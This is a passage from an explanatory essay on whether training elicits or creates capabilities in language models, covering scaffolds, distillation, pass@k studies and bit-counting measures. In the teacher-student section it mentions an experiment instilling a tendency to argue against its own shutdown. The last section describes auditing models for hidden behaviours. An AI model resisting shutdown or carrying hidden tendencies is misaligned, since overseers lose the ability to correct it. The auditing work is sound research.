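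The order of the attempts also mattered. When Sprague and colleagues left them unordered, so that a right answer no longer reliably came last, the trained model checked its answers less accurately on tasks outside its training. On puzzles with four numbers, it made 10.7 attempts on average instead of 2.3.

The best reply is that training seems to have made an occasional behaviour regular. Sprague and colleagues describe their method as a way to instil skills that a model does not show, but they also note that some untrained models already check and retry on puzzles like Countdown, though not consistently. In an example they print, a model writes that a result is wrong and tries a different combination.

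Multiplication is a better case for the critics, because Sprague and colleagues report that models don't naturally check and retry there. After training on Countdown alone, the model carried the habit over to multiplication, giving about two answers and two checks for each problem with three-digit numbers. Its average multiplication score was 35.0 per cent, against 29.8 for the starting model and 24.4 after reinforcement learning alone.

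The model's ability to judge its own answers carried over less well. Sprague and colleagues rate the checks with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a check misses cases and when it raises false alarms. The score for recognising correct answers was 0.96 on the training puzzles and 0.35 on multiplication. The model had learned to stop and check, but it often couldn't tell that its answer was right, so training can apparently teach a model to check its work without teaching it to check well.

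No method in the main comparison puts the starting model in a simple loop that prompts it to check and retry. Such a loop would show whether the model could already make use of checking and retrying before training. If the model scored about 25 per cent on the harder puzzles in this loop, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would have removed the need for the loop and added little else.

### A capacity that belongs to the pair

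Critics argue that the software company's main model and its watchdog delivered tested code only as a pair. The main model wrote the tests, and the watchdog detected when they were missing. Distillation then trained the main model to detect missing tests itself. In the critics' view, this doesn't show that the main model could do so all along, just as building a thermostat into a heater doesn't show that the old heater could regulate a room's temperature.

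This view fits cases in which two models do better together than either does alone, as Wang and colleagues' small model and its mentor did. Wen and colleagues take a similar view of their own system, defining self-improvement as something the main model and the hypernetwork do together. They say the system is limited because the two are still separate.

They also tested whether one model could absorb the lessons from many tasks. They merged the adapters from one set of tasks into a single adapter and gave the main model new tasks. It did considerably better than on a first attempt without the adapter. When they instead had Qwen-Plus summarise the advice as text and put the summary in the prompt, the main model hardly improved. If the adapter had only served as a reminder, one would expect the text to work about as well. But a summary loses detail, and Wen and colleagues found that the main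 model often had trouble following even sound advice in its prompt.

Before training, the four roles in *MapCoder-Lite* together solved fewer xCodeEval problems than the same model did from a plain prompt, but they solved more on two other programming benchmarks, by 9 problems to 6 and by 10 to 2. Dividing the work among several roles therefore helps on some problems and hurts on others. After training, the four roles still share one set of frozen weights, but each has its own adapter, and ordinary code still passes the work from one to the next. The training improved the roles, but the system still depends on combining them, so the model has not yet learned to do the job alone.

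A defender has a good answer when the watchdog is a copy of the model it watches. A heater and a thermostat are different machines, but two copies with the same weights are one model run twice. Similarly, a writer who finds a mistake in a letter after a night's sleep is still one person, and it seems natural to say that the writer had the ability to find it.

The copy's fresh prompt does contribute something, since the main model lacks one in the middle of a long task. The loop also gives the pair more computation. A language model does a limited amount of work for each token, and writing out intermediate steps lets it solve problems that it can't solve in one step. If the student learns to write its own checks, as Sprague and colleagues' model did, it keeps this advantage. If it has to produce the corrected answer directly, it must do the same work with fewer tokens. Training may then have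 to build a shortcut that the starting model lacked, even if that model could already do every step of the longer method.

### Steps that have to be within reach

Another argument is that a scaffold can contribute only so much. Much of the difficulty in scientific research lies in thinking of a hypothesis worth testing, designing an experiment that would settle it and working out what the result means. Researchers rarely write down how they do this, and even very able people find it hard to do consistently. A scaffold can remind a model to form a hypothesis and can discard poor ones, but if the model almost never produces a good one, there is almost nothing to keep. According to this argument, the gap can be closed at a reasonable cost only by changing what the model itself tends to write.

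The table of bits shows why compute matters here. A watchdog that keeps one hypothesis in a billion could convey nearly 30 bits with each one it keeps, but generating a billion attempts takes a lot of compute, and the watchdog has to recognise the right one. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. A model as weak as GPT-2 would almost never reach the correct answer to a hard problem, so it would earn almost no rewards to learn from, and training that works on a stronger model would barely start.

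People who make this argument make exceptions for written reasoning and for relevant outside material, such as the results of a search through published papers. Both change what a model can produce, but they regard each as a one-time improvement. A prompt could even contain the complete solution, but then somebody would have done the research before the model read it.

Others reply that most research combines existing ideas, often from distant fields. If so, a model that can search the whole literature needs less insight of its own, and where experiments are cheap and quick, it can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas. The two sides disagree about how much of research consists of steps a model can find by searching.

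If a scaffold can't supply a missing step, then success with a minimal scaffold shows that the main model could already do every step, as the defender claims. But the same reasoning suggests that training supplied a missing step when it produces a behaviour that no practical scaffold does. The software company's case supports the defender, because the main model wrote good tests the first time it was reminded.

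### Teachers of the same kind and of another

The source of the training text matters as well as its content. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes both large teachers and self-distillation, where a model learns from its own outputs, as standard parts of how laboratories train their leading models. Text from a different model often makes the student worse at other tasks. If distillation only brought out what the student already had, a clear explanation from any good teacher should work without this side effect.

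De la Fuente and Conmy trained a student model, Qwen3.5-4B, on answers rewritten either by GPT-4.1 or by the student itself, keeping the content nearly the same. They wanted to give the student either a concern for animal welfare or a tendency to argue against its own shutdown. GPT-4.1 wrote the original answers showing the trait, and the rewrites made the reasons more explicit. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the stronger trait, but they also caused a larger drop in the student's score on graduate-level science questions.

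Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the science score, so a weak teacher can't be the explanation. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved the score about as well as the student's own rewrites did. De la Fuente and Conmy conclude that preserving the score depends on how close the text is to the student's own way of writing.

A likely reason is that the student takes on the other model's style of reasoning and then reasons badly in it. In experiments with Qwen and Llama students, training on another model's ordinary chat answers did the most harm to mathematics that needs long working, and little harm to multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. Qwen models got worse even when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A little training on the student's own earlier answers, on unrelated topics, usually restored most of what it had lost. Starting its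 answer with a few words in its old style usually did the same, which suggests that the student could still do the mathematics but the new style got in the way.

Training a model on another model's text can hide a capacity without removing it, and a short course of further training can bring it back. The defender can cite this as a sudden improvement after training that was not new learning. But this is clear only because testers had seen the student do the mathematics before. The defender has no such evidence for the software company's model, because nobody had seen it test its code unasked.

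The animal-welfare result supports the critics more than the defender. The other model's text gave the student a stronger trait than its own text did, but with side effects elsewhere, as one would expect if the text brought in something foreign. De la Fuente and Conmy found that developers can mostly avoid such side effects. They trained Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude that were meant to reduce selfish misconduct, and mixed in the student's own answers to ordinary requests. The student kept the intended behaviour and most of its science score. When they added the student's own answers only after the training on Claude's answers, the score recovered but the intended behaviour faded. Answers by Sonnet to the same ordinary requests did not restore the score.

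A mismatch between teacher and student can also make the student lose its own behaviour without gaining the teacher's. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) examines a form of on-policy distillation that scores only the tokens the student wrote. In some contexts, training made the student's top token less likely, while the probability it gave to the teacher's top token stayed near zero. When this happened to the token that ends an answer, the student could no longer stop properly and began to repeat itself. The teacher didn't help, because it also tended to repeat itself when it continued the student's repetitive text.

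A teacher that is a copy of the student avoids much of this trouble. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes how, when such a teacher has a hint in its prompt, the student learns what the model can infer from the hint rather than learning to copy it. An error in the hint affects the student only as far as the error is already plausible to the model. This resembles the defender's account of the software company, in which a short question led the main model to use knowledge it already had.

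The choice of training method also seems to matter less when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that, in this case, plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text can match a specialist trained with reinforcement learning, and that on-policy distillation has no clear advantage. The software company used plain fine-tuning on text from its own model, so we would expect it to succeed whether or not the capacity was there before.

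Even when the teacher is a copy of the student, the result depends on how the student works during training. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the teacher saw a correct answer or solution that the student did not. The student later did better than the starting model if it answered directly during training, but worse if it reasoned at length, although the teacher and the reference solutions were the same. The student's answers also became longer, and the program scored a different share of each one, so we can't tell from this comparison which change reversed the result. But the experiment does show that a gain after distillation isn't simply a measure of how much information the teacher had to give.

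## The case that having a capacity is a matter of degree

Defenders and critics of the prior-capacity view both assume that the starting model either had the capacity or lacked it. A third group argues that capacity is a matter of degree, because a yes or no hides differences in how many attempts, how much help or how much training a model needs to produce the behaviour. The software company's model needed a four-word question before it wrote good tests. Another model might write them unasked once in a thousand sessions, or only after training on somebody else's examples.

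### Almost any text is possible

Asking whether the starting model could already produce a given output is a poor test of prior capacity, because for a language model the answer is nearly always yes. The last step of the model's calculation, the softmax, turns a list of scores into probabilities, none of which is exactly zero. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it isn't zero either. The starting model therefore gives some tiny probability to a flawless payment page, and also to a correct proof of a theorem nobody has proved yet.

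Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could give any answer that a real model gives, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular 20-token answer is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Hardly anyone would say that UNIFORM can answer questions.

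The program that picks the tokens can also change this trivial yes to an equally uninformative no. Under top-p sampling, a common method, with p set to 0.95, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95 per cent and discards the rest. The model then cannot produce any text that needs a discarded token, even though its weights have not changed.

### Accessible support

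Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, replace "possible" with "possible in practice". Their term accessible support means the set of behaviours that a model can produce within finite limits on things like sampling and search. If training makes behaviours inside this set more reliable, they call it elicitation. If it brings new behaviours into the set, they call it creation. They distinguish four regimes:

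- Covered by demonstrations. The model already produces the behaviour fairly reliably, and the training examples contain plenty of it. Training makes it steadier. Following a required format is often a case of this.
- In the rare tail. The behaviour seldom appears in a single attempt but does appear in many. Training that picks out the rare successes can make them common.
- Behind a barrier. To reach the behaviour, the model has to get through a long series of unlikely or unstable steps. Ordinary sampling rarely gets to the end, so developers have to change how the attempts come about, for example by checking steps along the way or by giving the model tools.
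- Unsupported. Neither the model's attempts nor the training examples ever contain the behaviour, so training has nothing to strengthen. The model needs new information or a different design.

Li and Liu define the last regime by a probability of exactly zero, but they also point out that a softmax gives almost every text a probability above zero. The regime makes better sense as a limit, for behaviours so unlikely that no realistic number of attempts would produce them, such as producing a name that a researcher has just invented.

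Li and Liu developed the scheme for a different debate, about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They argue that calling the first imitation and the second discovery doesn't show whether a capacity is new. Fine-tuning can add a great deal if its examples come from a stronger model or a long search, while reinforcement learning may only make existing answers more frequent. A fair comparison would set reinforcement learning against fine-tuning on examples selected by a checker, since ordinary examples may contain none of the rare successes. On this account, what matters for the software company is the source of its transcripts, which was the main model with a question in its prompt.

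### How far reweighting can reach

Many forms of reinforcement learning reward good answers but also penalise the model for moving away from where it started. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, q(y|x) the probability after training, and R the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β · KL(q ‖ p₀),

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved and β sets the price of moving.

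At the best balance, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The benefit of adding a little probability to an answer is R − β · (log(q/p₀) + 1), so at that point the benefit must be the same for every answer. It follows that log(q/p₀) equals R/β plus a constant, which gives

q*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R/β).

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β), a factor that grows with the answer's reward R. Selection by a watchdog follows the same formula, with the answer's pass rate in place of exp(R/β).

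If one behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A behaviour that started at 1 in 10,000 ends up with odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of about 69 per cent. One that started at 1 in a billion reaches only about 0.002 per cent. The table also covers two other values of β.

| Probability before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
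|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 94% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.002% | 33% |

A large jump in a score is therefore weak evidence that training created anything. Li and Liu point out that a rare behaviour overtakes a common one once its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the odds against it. For the behaviour at 1 in 10,000, this happens when β falls below about 0.11. Training has then amplified something the model already did occasionally, though someone who saw only the scores might think the model had suddenly acquired an ability.

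The table also shows that the boundary between elicitation and creation depends on β. With β at 0.1, training leaves the one-in-a-billion behaviour almost as rare as before, but with β at 0.05 the behaviour becomes quite common. However, the formula describes the best possible end point of training, and a developer would need about a billion attempts, on average, to see the behaviour once and reward it.

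### A hundred easy steps

On a long task, a model can be good at every step and still almost never finish. Suppose the payment page takes 100 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the main model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all 100 steps right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 in 100,000. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99 per cent, it finishes about 37 per cent of the time.

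A watchdog can make up exactly this difference. If it catches every wrong step and gives the main model one more try, both tries fail only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Each step then succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the pair completes 37 per cent of its pages. The main model takes about 110 steps per session, or 300 for each working page. If the watchdog judged only finished pages, the main model would need about 37,600 sessions, or nearly 3.8 million steps, to produce one that worked.

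Distillation could then raise the main model's own rate from 90 to 99 per cent. This is a modest change for each step, where the odds of success rise from 9:1 to 99:1. But the odds of finishing the whole page grow about 22,000 times, the same factor as in the example with β at 0.1. In theory, reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished pages could also get the model to finish 37 per cent of them. In practice it would have almost nothing to reward, because only about 2 in 10,000 groups of eight attempts would contain a finished page. Li and Liu have this kind of barrier in mind, and a watchdog that checks each step gets past it.

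Both of the earlier views describe this case correctly. A defender can say that the starting model could do every step and that the watchdog did none of them. A critic can reply that the starting model couldn't deliver a working page in any number of sessions a company would pay for. They disagree only if one uses "the capacity" to mean the steps and the other uses it to mean the finished page.

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, and real errors often are not. A model that always gets the same one of 100 steps wrong also has an average of 99 per cent, but it never completes the task. A second try doesn't help if the main model holds a false belief about refunds and repeats the mistake. To tell independent errors from repeated ones, a developer has to run the same task many times and check whether it always fails at the same step.

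### Testing by sampling

Running a model many times is also the most direct way to find out what it could already do before training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The paper uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a problem that it solves 1 per cent of the time, that chance is 92 per cent over 256 attempts.

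Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the starting model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made the model find good answers more often but gave it no new ways of reasoning.

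A model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read each model's working for the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, where less than 5 per cent of its attempts were right. The starting model had at least one sound piece of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork. The researchers also concede that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would include the right answer. They reply that the starting models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

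They also measured how much of this reach the training had put to use, by subtracting the trained model's score at one attempt from the starting model's score at 256. The gap stayed above 40 percentage points for every training method they tried. Distillation from a stronger model had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than its starting model at every number of attempts. That result doesn't apply to the software company, which had no stronger teacher.

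Other researchers soon disputed the conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) accepts that a shift in probabilities alone would explain the curves, but calls the hypothesis that all the correct reasoning was already in the base model "adventurous". It argues that the training encourages correct reasoning even though the checker looks only at the answer.

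*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) accepts that trained models can fall behind their starting models, but finds that the losses were concentrated on problems the starting model rarely solved. If the starting model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain a right answer only about 8 per cent of the time, so training seldom has a correct solution to reinforce. In an experiment with 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost some of these rare solutions, while a variant that held the model close to its starting point on risky problems preserved them.

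Yang (2026) gives the most careful reply in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, where he questions whether the curves cross at all. Researchers calculate neighbouring points on a curve from the same answers, so separate error bars at each point can't establish a crossing. Yang tested nine published models on 1,000 problems, with limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one showed a crossing that met his standard, and it did so narrowly and no longer met it once he allowed for the number of comparisons. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. All four curves crossed visibly, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance. Those three may still be real. In one of the comparisons, Yang estimated that the test had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a loss of the size he expected.

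The result depended heavily on the length limit. Starting models tend to write longer answers, and a program counts an answer as wrong if it is cut off before the end. For a model called DeepScaleR, Yang found no crossing at 8,000 tokens, a visible but uncertain one at 16,000 and a well-supported one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the starting model reached the limit in 30.6 per cent of its answers and DeepScaleR in 12.2 per cent.

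Yang therefore ran a cleaner test with a 32,000-token limit and 1,060 competition problems that he had checked for overlap with his other problem sets and with DeepScaleR's training data. The table gives the trained model's lead over its starting model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Well-supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
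| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

Whether or not the curves cross, nearly all of the trained models' lead disappears by 128 attempts. This is good evidence that the starting models could already achieve most of the gain if given 128 attempts. But equal averages can hide gains on some problems and losses on others, and Yang found large changes of both kinds. ProRL's starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

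On average, training improved performance on the hard problems. The loss at high k came from 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the starting model could solve. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, and it still failed on most of them when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of correct working to start from. So training had put some solutions out of reach, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, while making many others easy.

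In his last experiment, Yang trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested each version with up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the starting model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, while the version trained by ordinary fine-tuning stayed ahead of the starting model throughout. This fits Li and Liu's warning against treating fine-tuning as the weaker method.

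The software company could run the sampling test on its own starting model by giving it a thousand programming tasks with no watchdog and counting the sessions in which it tested its code. If it did so in 50 of them, distillation strengthened an existing habit. If it did so in none, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the starting model would test its code unprompted in fewer than about 1 in 300 sessions, and would know roughly how much training had changed that rate.

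### What it is for a model to be able to do something

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer a definition of ability that makes clear what a model's successes are evidence of, which a count alone does not. In their view, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at X. They call this aiming "trying" for convenience, but they don't claim that a model tries in the way a person does.

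They also propose a test of whether an output counts as an attempt. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". A model that has just been told to write 57 whatever the question fails this test, because it would still write 57 when 23 becomes 24. UNIFORM also fails, so its lucky answers are not evidence of ability.

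The definition supports the defender on one point in the software company case. When the main model reported its work without running a test, it hadn't attempted one, and under this definition a missing attempt doesn't count against the ability. When the question came, the model attempted tests and wrote good ones. Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as one of the conditions, so on their account the starting model was able to write tests.

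But they distinguish a general ability from the ability to do something in a particular deployment, where the developers fix most of the conditions. Their example is a model behind a filter that blocks all its harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to write harmful text but lacks the ability in that deployment. The payment page is the reverse case, because the model does worse without its watchdog. If a customer runs the main model alone, with a prompt that never mentions tests, the model can test code in general but doesn't deliver tested code in that deployment.

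The definition is harder to apply to more complex scaffolds. Harding and Sharadin count simple additions around a model as conditions, but they think a complex chain of model calls amounts to a new model. A four-word question is clearly a simple addition, while a watchdog that plans the work, corrects each step and rewrites the results probably isn't. Harding and Sharadin don't specify exactly when additions become complex enough to make a new model.

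They likewise treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success doesn't directly count as the old model's success. But if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, they accept it as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation required could measure how hard the ability was to bring out. This is reasonable, but a little computation can also be enough to teach a model a simple habit from nothing, so quick fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that the old model had the ability.

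Their definition involves degrees in two other places. The first is reliability, which has no fixed threshold. We want a model to add numbers correctly nearly every time, but a single success at writing hate speech may be worrying. The second comes from a problem they raise themselves. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Their possible remedy is to require that the attempt be practically available to the model, which they measure by the probability that the model makes it. The definition would then depend on a probability, even though it is yes-or-no in form.

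### Stating the budget

Critics of this view can say that the budgets are arbitrary. If the main model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it has a 0.7 per cent chance of producing at least one working payment page in 256 sessions and a 93 per cent chance in 100,000. Anyone can therefore choose a budget that makes the capacity count as present or absent. Li and Liu make this easier than they need to, because their budgets cover optimisation as well as sampling. With a large enough training budget, even a network of random weights would count as having the capacity for English. They acknowledge that accessible support has no single correct measure.

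The reply is that people should state their budget when they make a claim about capacity. "The starting model had the capacity" is hard to test, but others can check the claim that "without a cue, the starting model tests its code in at least one of 100 sessions on most tasks". A full statement gives the model, the sampling settings, the length limit, the number of attempts, any help in the prompt and how a success is recognised. These details matter because, in Yang's results for DeepScaleR, changing the length limit alone changed the conclusion.

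Yue and colleagues had an answer key, so they could count one right answer among 256 as a success. A user without a key has no way to tell which of the 256 is right. A model with a high pass@k can therefore be useless to that user but valuable to somebody with a reliable checker.

Which budget makes sense also depends on the purpose of the claim. A customer buying a payment page needs to know what the model does in one session with no cue. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities needs a much larger budget, as large as a determined user could manage. The two can reach opposite verdicts on the same model without contradicting each other. In other cases the budget hardly matters. UNIFORM, for example, would not produce a working payment page in the lifetime of the universe.

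Another way to avoid picking one budget is to compare models across all of them. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, uses "grasp" to mean the performance a system can reach at each level of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. One system has a better grasp than another if it performs at least as well at every level of work. If each attempt counts as one unit of work, neither DeepScaleR nor its starting model has the better grasp, because DeepScaleR leads at one attempt and trails at 128. Which of them has more capacity therefore depends on how many attempts they get.

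Sunehag adds that the answer depends on what counts as the system. If the system is only the main model's weights, then "has this been tested?" is outside information, which a fair comparison has to count as help. If the system also includes the watchdog, the question is one of the system's own intermediate results, and the work of producing it counts toward the total work instead. People who say that a model knows how to do something sometimes mean the weights and sometimes the whole arrangement, and part of the disagreement between defenders and critics comes from switching between the two.

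## How much the training had to write into the weights

The software company trained its main model on a few thousand sessions, but it never checked whether ten would have been enough. If the starting model already had the capacity to test its code unasked, a little training should bring it out; otherwise, training should have to add more. Researchers have begun to measure how much training has to add, in bits, examples and the number of weights that have to change.

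The number of training examples can be a misleading measure of how much information they contain. A yes-or-no answer usually carries one bit or less, while a worked solution of several thousand tokens can carry thousands of bits. The 1,000 reasoning traces in *s1* may therefore contain far more information than 1,000 multiple-choice answers.

### Counting bits instead of examples

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes excess description length (EDL), a measure that estimates how many bits of generalisable information a model takes from its training data.

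EDL starts from the loss on each training example, which in fine-tuning is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A model that gives the correct text a probability of 1 in 8 has a loss of 3 bits, and one that gives it about 71 per cent has a loss of 0.5. The formula is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test), summed over the n training examples.

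Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

Suppose two training runs both start at a loss of 3.0 bits and end at 0.5. In the fast run, the loss is 3.0 on the first example, 1.0 on the second and 0.5 on all the rest. In the slow run, the loss falls by 0.01 per example over 250 examples.

| Run | Loss above the final 0.5, example by example | EDL |
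|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5, 0.5, then 0 | 3 bits |
| Slow | 2.50, 2.49, 2.48 and so on down to 0.01 | about 314 bits |

Tests run only before and after training would show the same improvement in both models. The fast run looks like elicitation, because two examples were enough to show the model what to do, while the slow run looks more like teaching.

Donoway and colleagues explain the sum by imagining two people with identical models and the same list of questions. One of them also has the answers and sends them one at a time, in a code that uses shorter messages for answers the model gives a higher probability. Both people train their copies of the model on each answer as it arrives. The total length of the messages is the sum of the losses. EDL subtracts the part of that length that comes from detail even the finished model can't predict. The remainder measures what the copies learned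 that also helps with new questions. If the answers were random, the copies might memorise them but would get no better at new questions, so the EDL would be about zero.

EDL also depends on how developers train the model. If a higher learning rate made the loss in the slow run fall by 0.1 per example, over 25 examples, the EDL would be 32.5 bits instead of 314, even though the starting point and the result would be the same. So no fixed number of bits separates elicitation from teaching, and EDL is useful for comparing two models or two behaviours only if the training method is the same.

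In the software company's case, suppose that when the starting model has finished the payment page, it gives running a test next a probability of 1 in 1,000. The first training session in which a test follows then costs about 10 bits at that point. If this one session raised the probability to 90 per cent, the EDL for the choice would be about 9.8 bits. (Donoway and colleagues put the most that a single yes-or-no label can contribute at one bit, but their own formula gives more when the label is a surprise.)

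The rest of the transcript would also add bits, because the model would be learning its wording and layout. Models tend to pick up format early and quickly, which can look like a skill suddenly appearing. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that matter for the question. For the company, those are the tokens where the model chooses between testing and reporting.

### Signs of elicitation and teaching

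*Bits That Count*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measures EDL on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example brought out much of the best performance the model could reach.

This reasoning would be circular if quick learning were the only sign that a model already had a skill. Donoway and colleagues report an experiment that avoids this problem. They first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, and then measured how much information it needed to learn a related task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This result is the best evidence that EDL measures what it is supposed to, because it shows that prior knowledge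 can make EDL small.

The way EDL grows with the size of the training set also helps distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, each additional example adds less EDL than the one before. In teaching, the amount added per example can rise at first, because a skill with many parts may not work until the model has seen most of them. If a task has 50 parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all. A habit such as testing finished code may have too few parts to produce this rise, even in a model that has never had the habit. Comparing totals is therefore likely to be more useful to the company than examining the shape of the curve.

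### Training only a few numbers

Another way to limit what training can add is to let it change very few parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and others trained only a small random selection of parameters. With 10 to 100 parameters, they recovered up to 50 per cent of the gap in performance between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. To recover 95 per cent, they needed thousands to tens of thousands.

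If each parameter is a 16-bit number, 100 of them can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. Their positions were chosen at random, so they carry no information about the task. In the best cases, then, half of the improvement took no more information than fits in a couple of sentences of plain text. Like the bound on what a watchdog can add by selection, this rules out training having supplied a large body of knowledge, though it could still have supplied a short rule that the model lacked.

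Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. It builds on LoRA, a common technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small adapter to go with them. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million numbers. TinyLoRA replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

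U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which W acts most strongly. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many layers can share. Training can therefore do little more than recombine what W already does in those directions.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's performance on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, when Morris and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning and by ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions.

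| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. However, the 15-point gain may be greatly overstated, because elsewhere in the paper Morris and colleagues give the same untrained model a score of 88.2 per cent, taken from another group's work. Measured from that score, 13 numbers added less than four points. The average over six mathematics tests, which leaves more room for improvement, rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 with 13 numbers and to 55.2 with full training, so 13 numbers recovered about two-thirds of the gain. Part of that gain could come from learning the answer format, since the training rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer.

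Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does better than fine-tuning on written solutions when updates are tiny because its signal is sparse and clean. The reward for each attempt carries at most one bit, which indicates only whether the answer was right. A written solution also contains wording, layout and choices of method. Fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so the few trainable parameters fill up with details that don't help.

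Fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance from the same starting model, which makes it harder to judge prior capacity by the size of an update. The software company fine-tuned its model on whole transcripts, so the weights could have changed far more than testing required. However, the transcripts came from the company's own model, and Morris and colleagues note that fine-tuning may behave differently on a model's own text.

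### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned the idea into a test that an outside auditor could run. They take behaviours that a model can produce and ask whether it has a hidden tendency to produce them. The dispute about the software company is similar, because the company's main model could clearly write tests when asked.

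The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour.
2. Choose a random fraction p of the trainable parameters and train only those on the examples, usually for 100 steps.
3. Every ten steps or so, have another language model score the trained model's answers to new prompts for the behaviour.
4. Divide that score by the score of a copy in which all the trainable parameters were free to change: R = e(M_t,p) / e(M_t,1). Here e is the score, and M_t,p is the model after t steps with a fraction p of its parameters in training. An R of 1 means that the fraction did as well as the whole.
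5. Repeat the test on a control, which is either a similar model without the behaviour or a behaviour that the model has no known tendency towards.

A hidden tendency should produce a higher R at the end of training than the control does.

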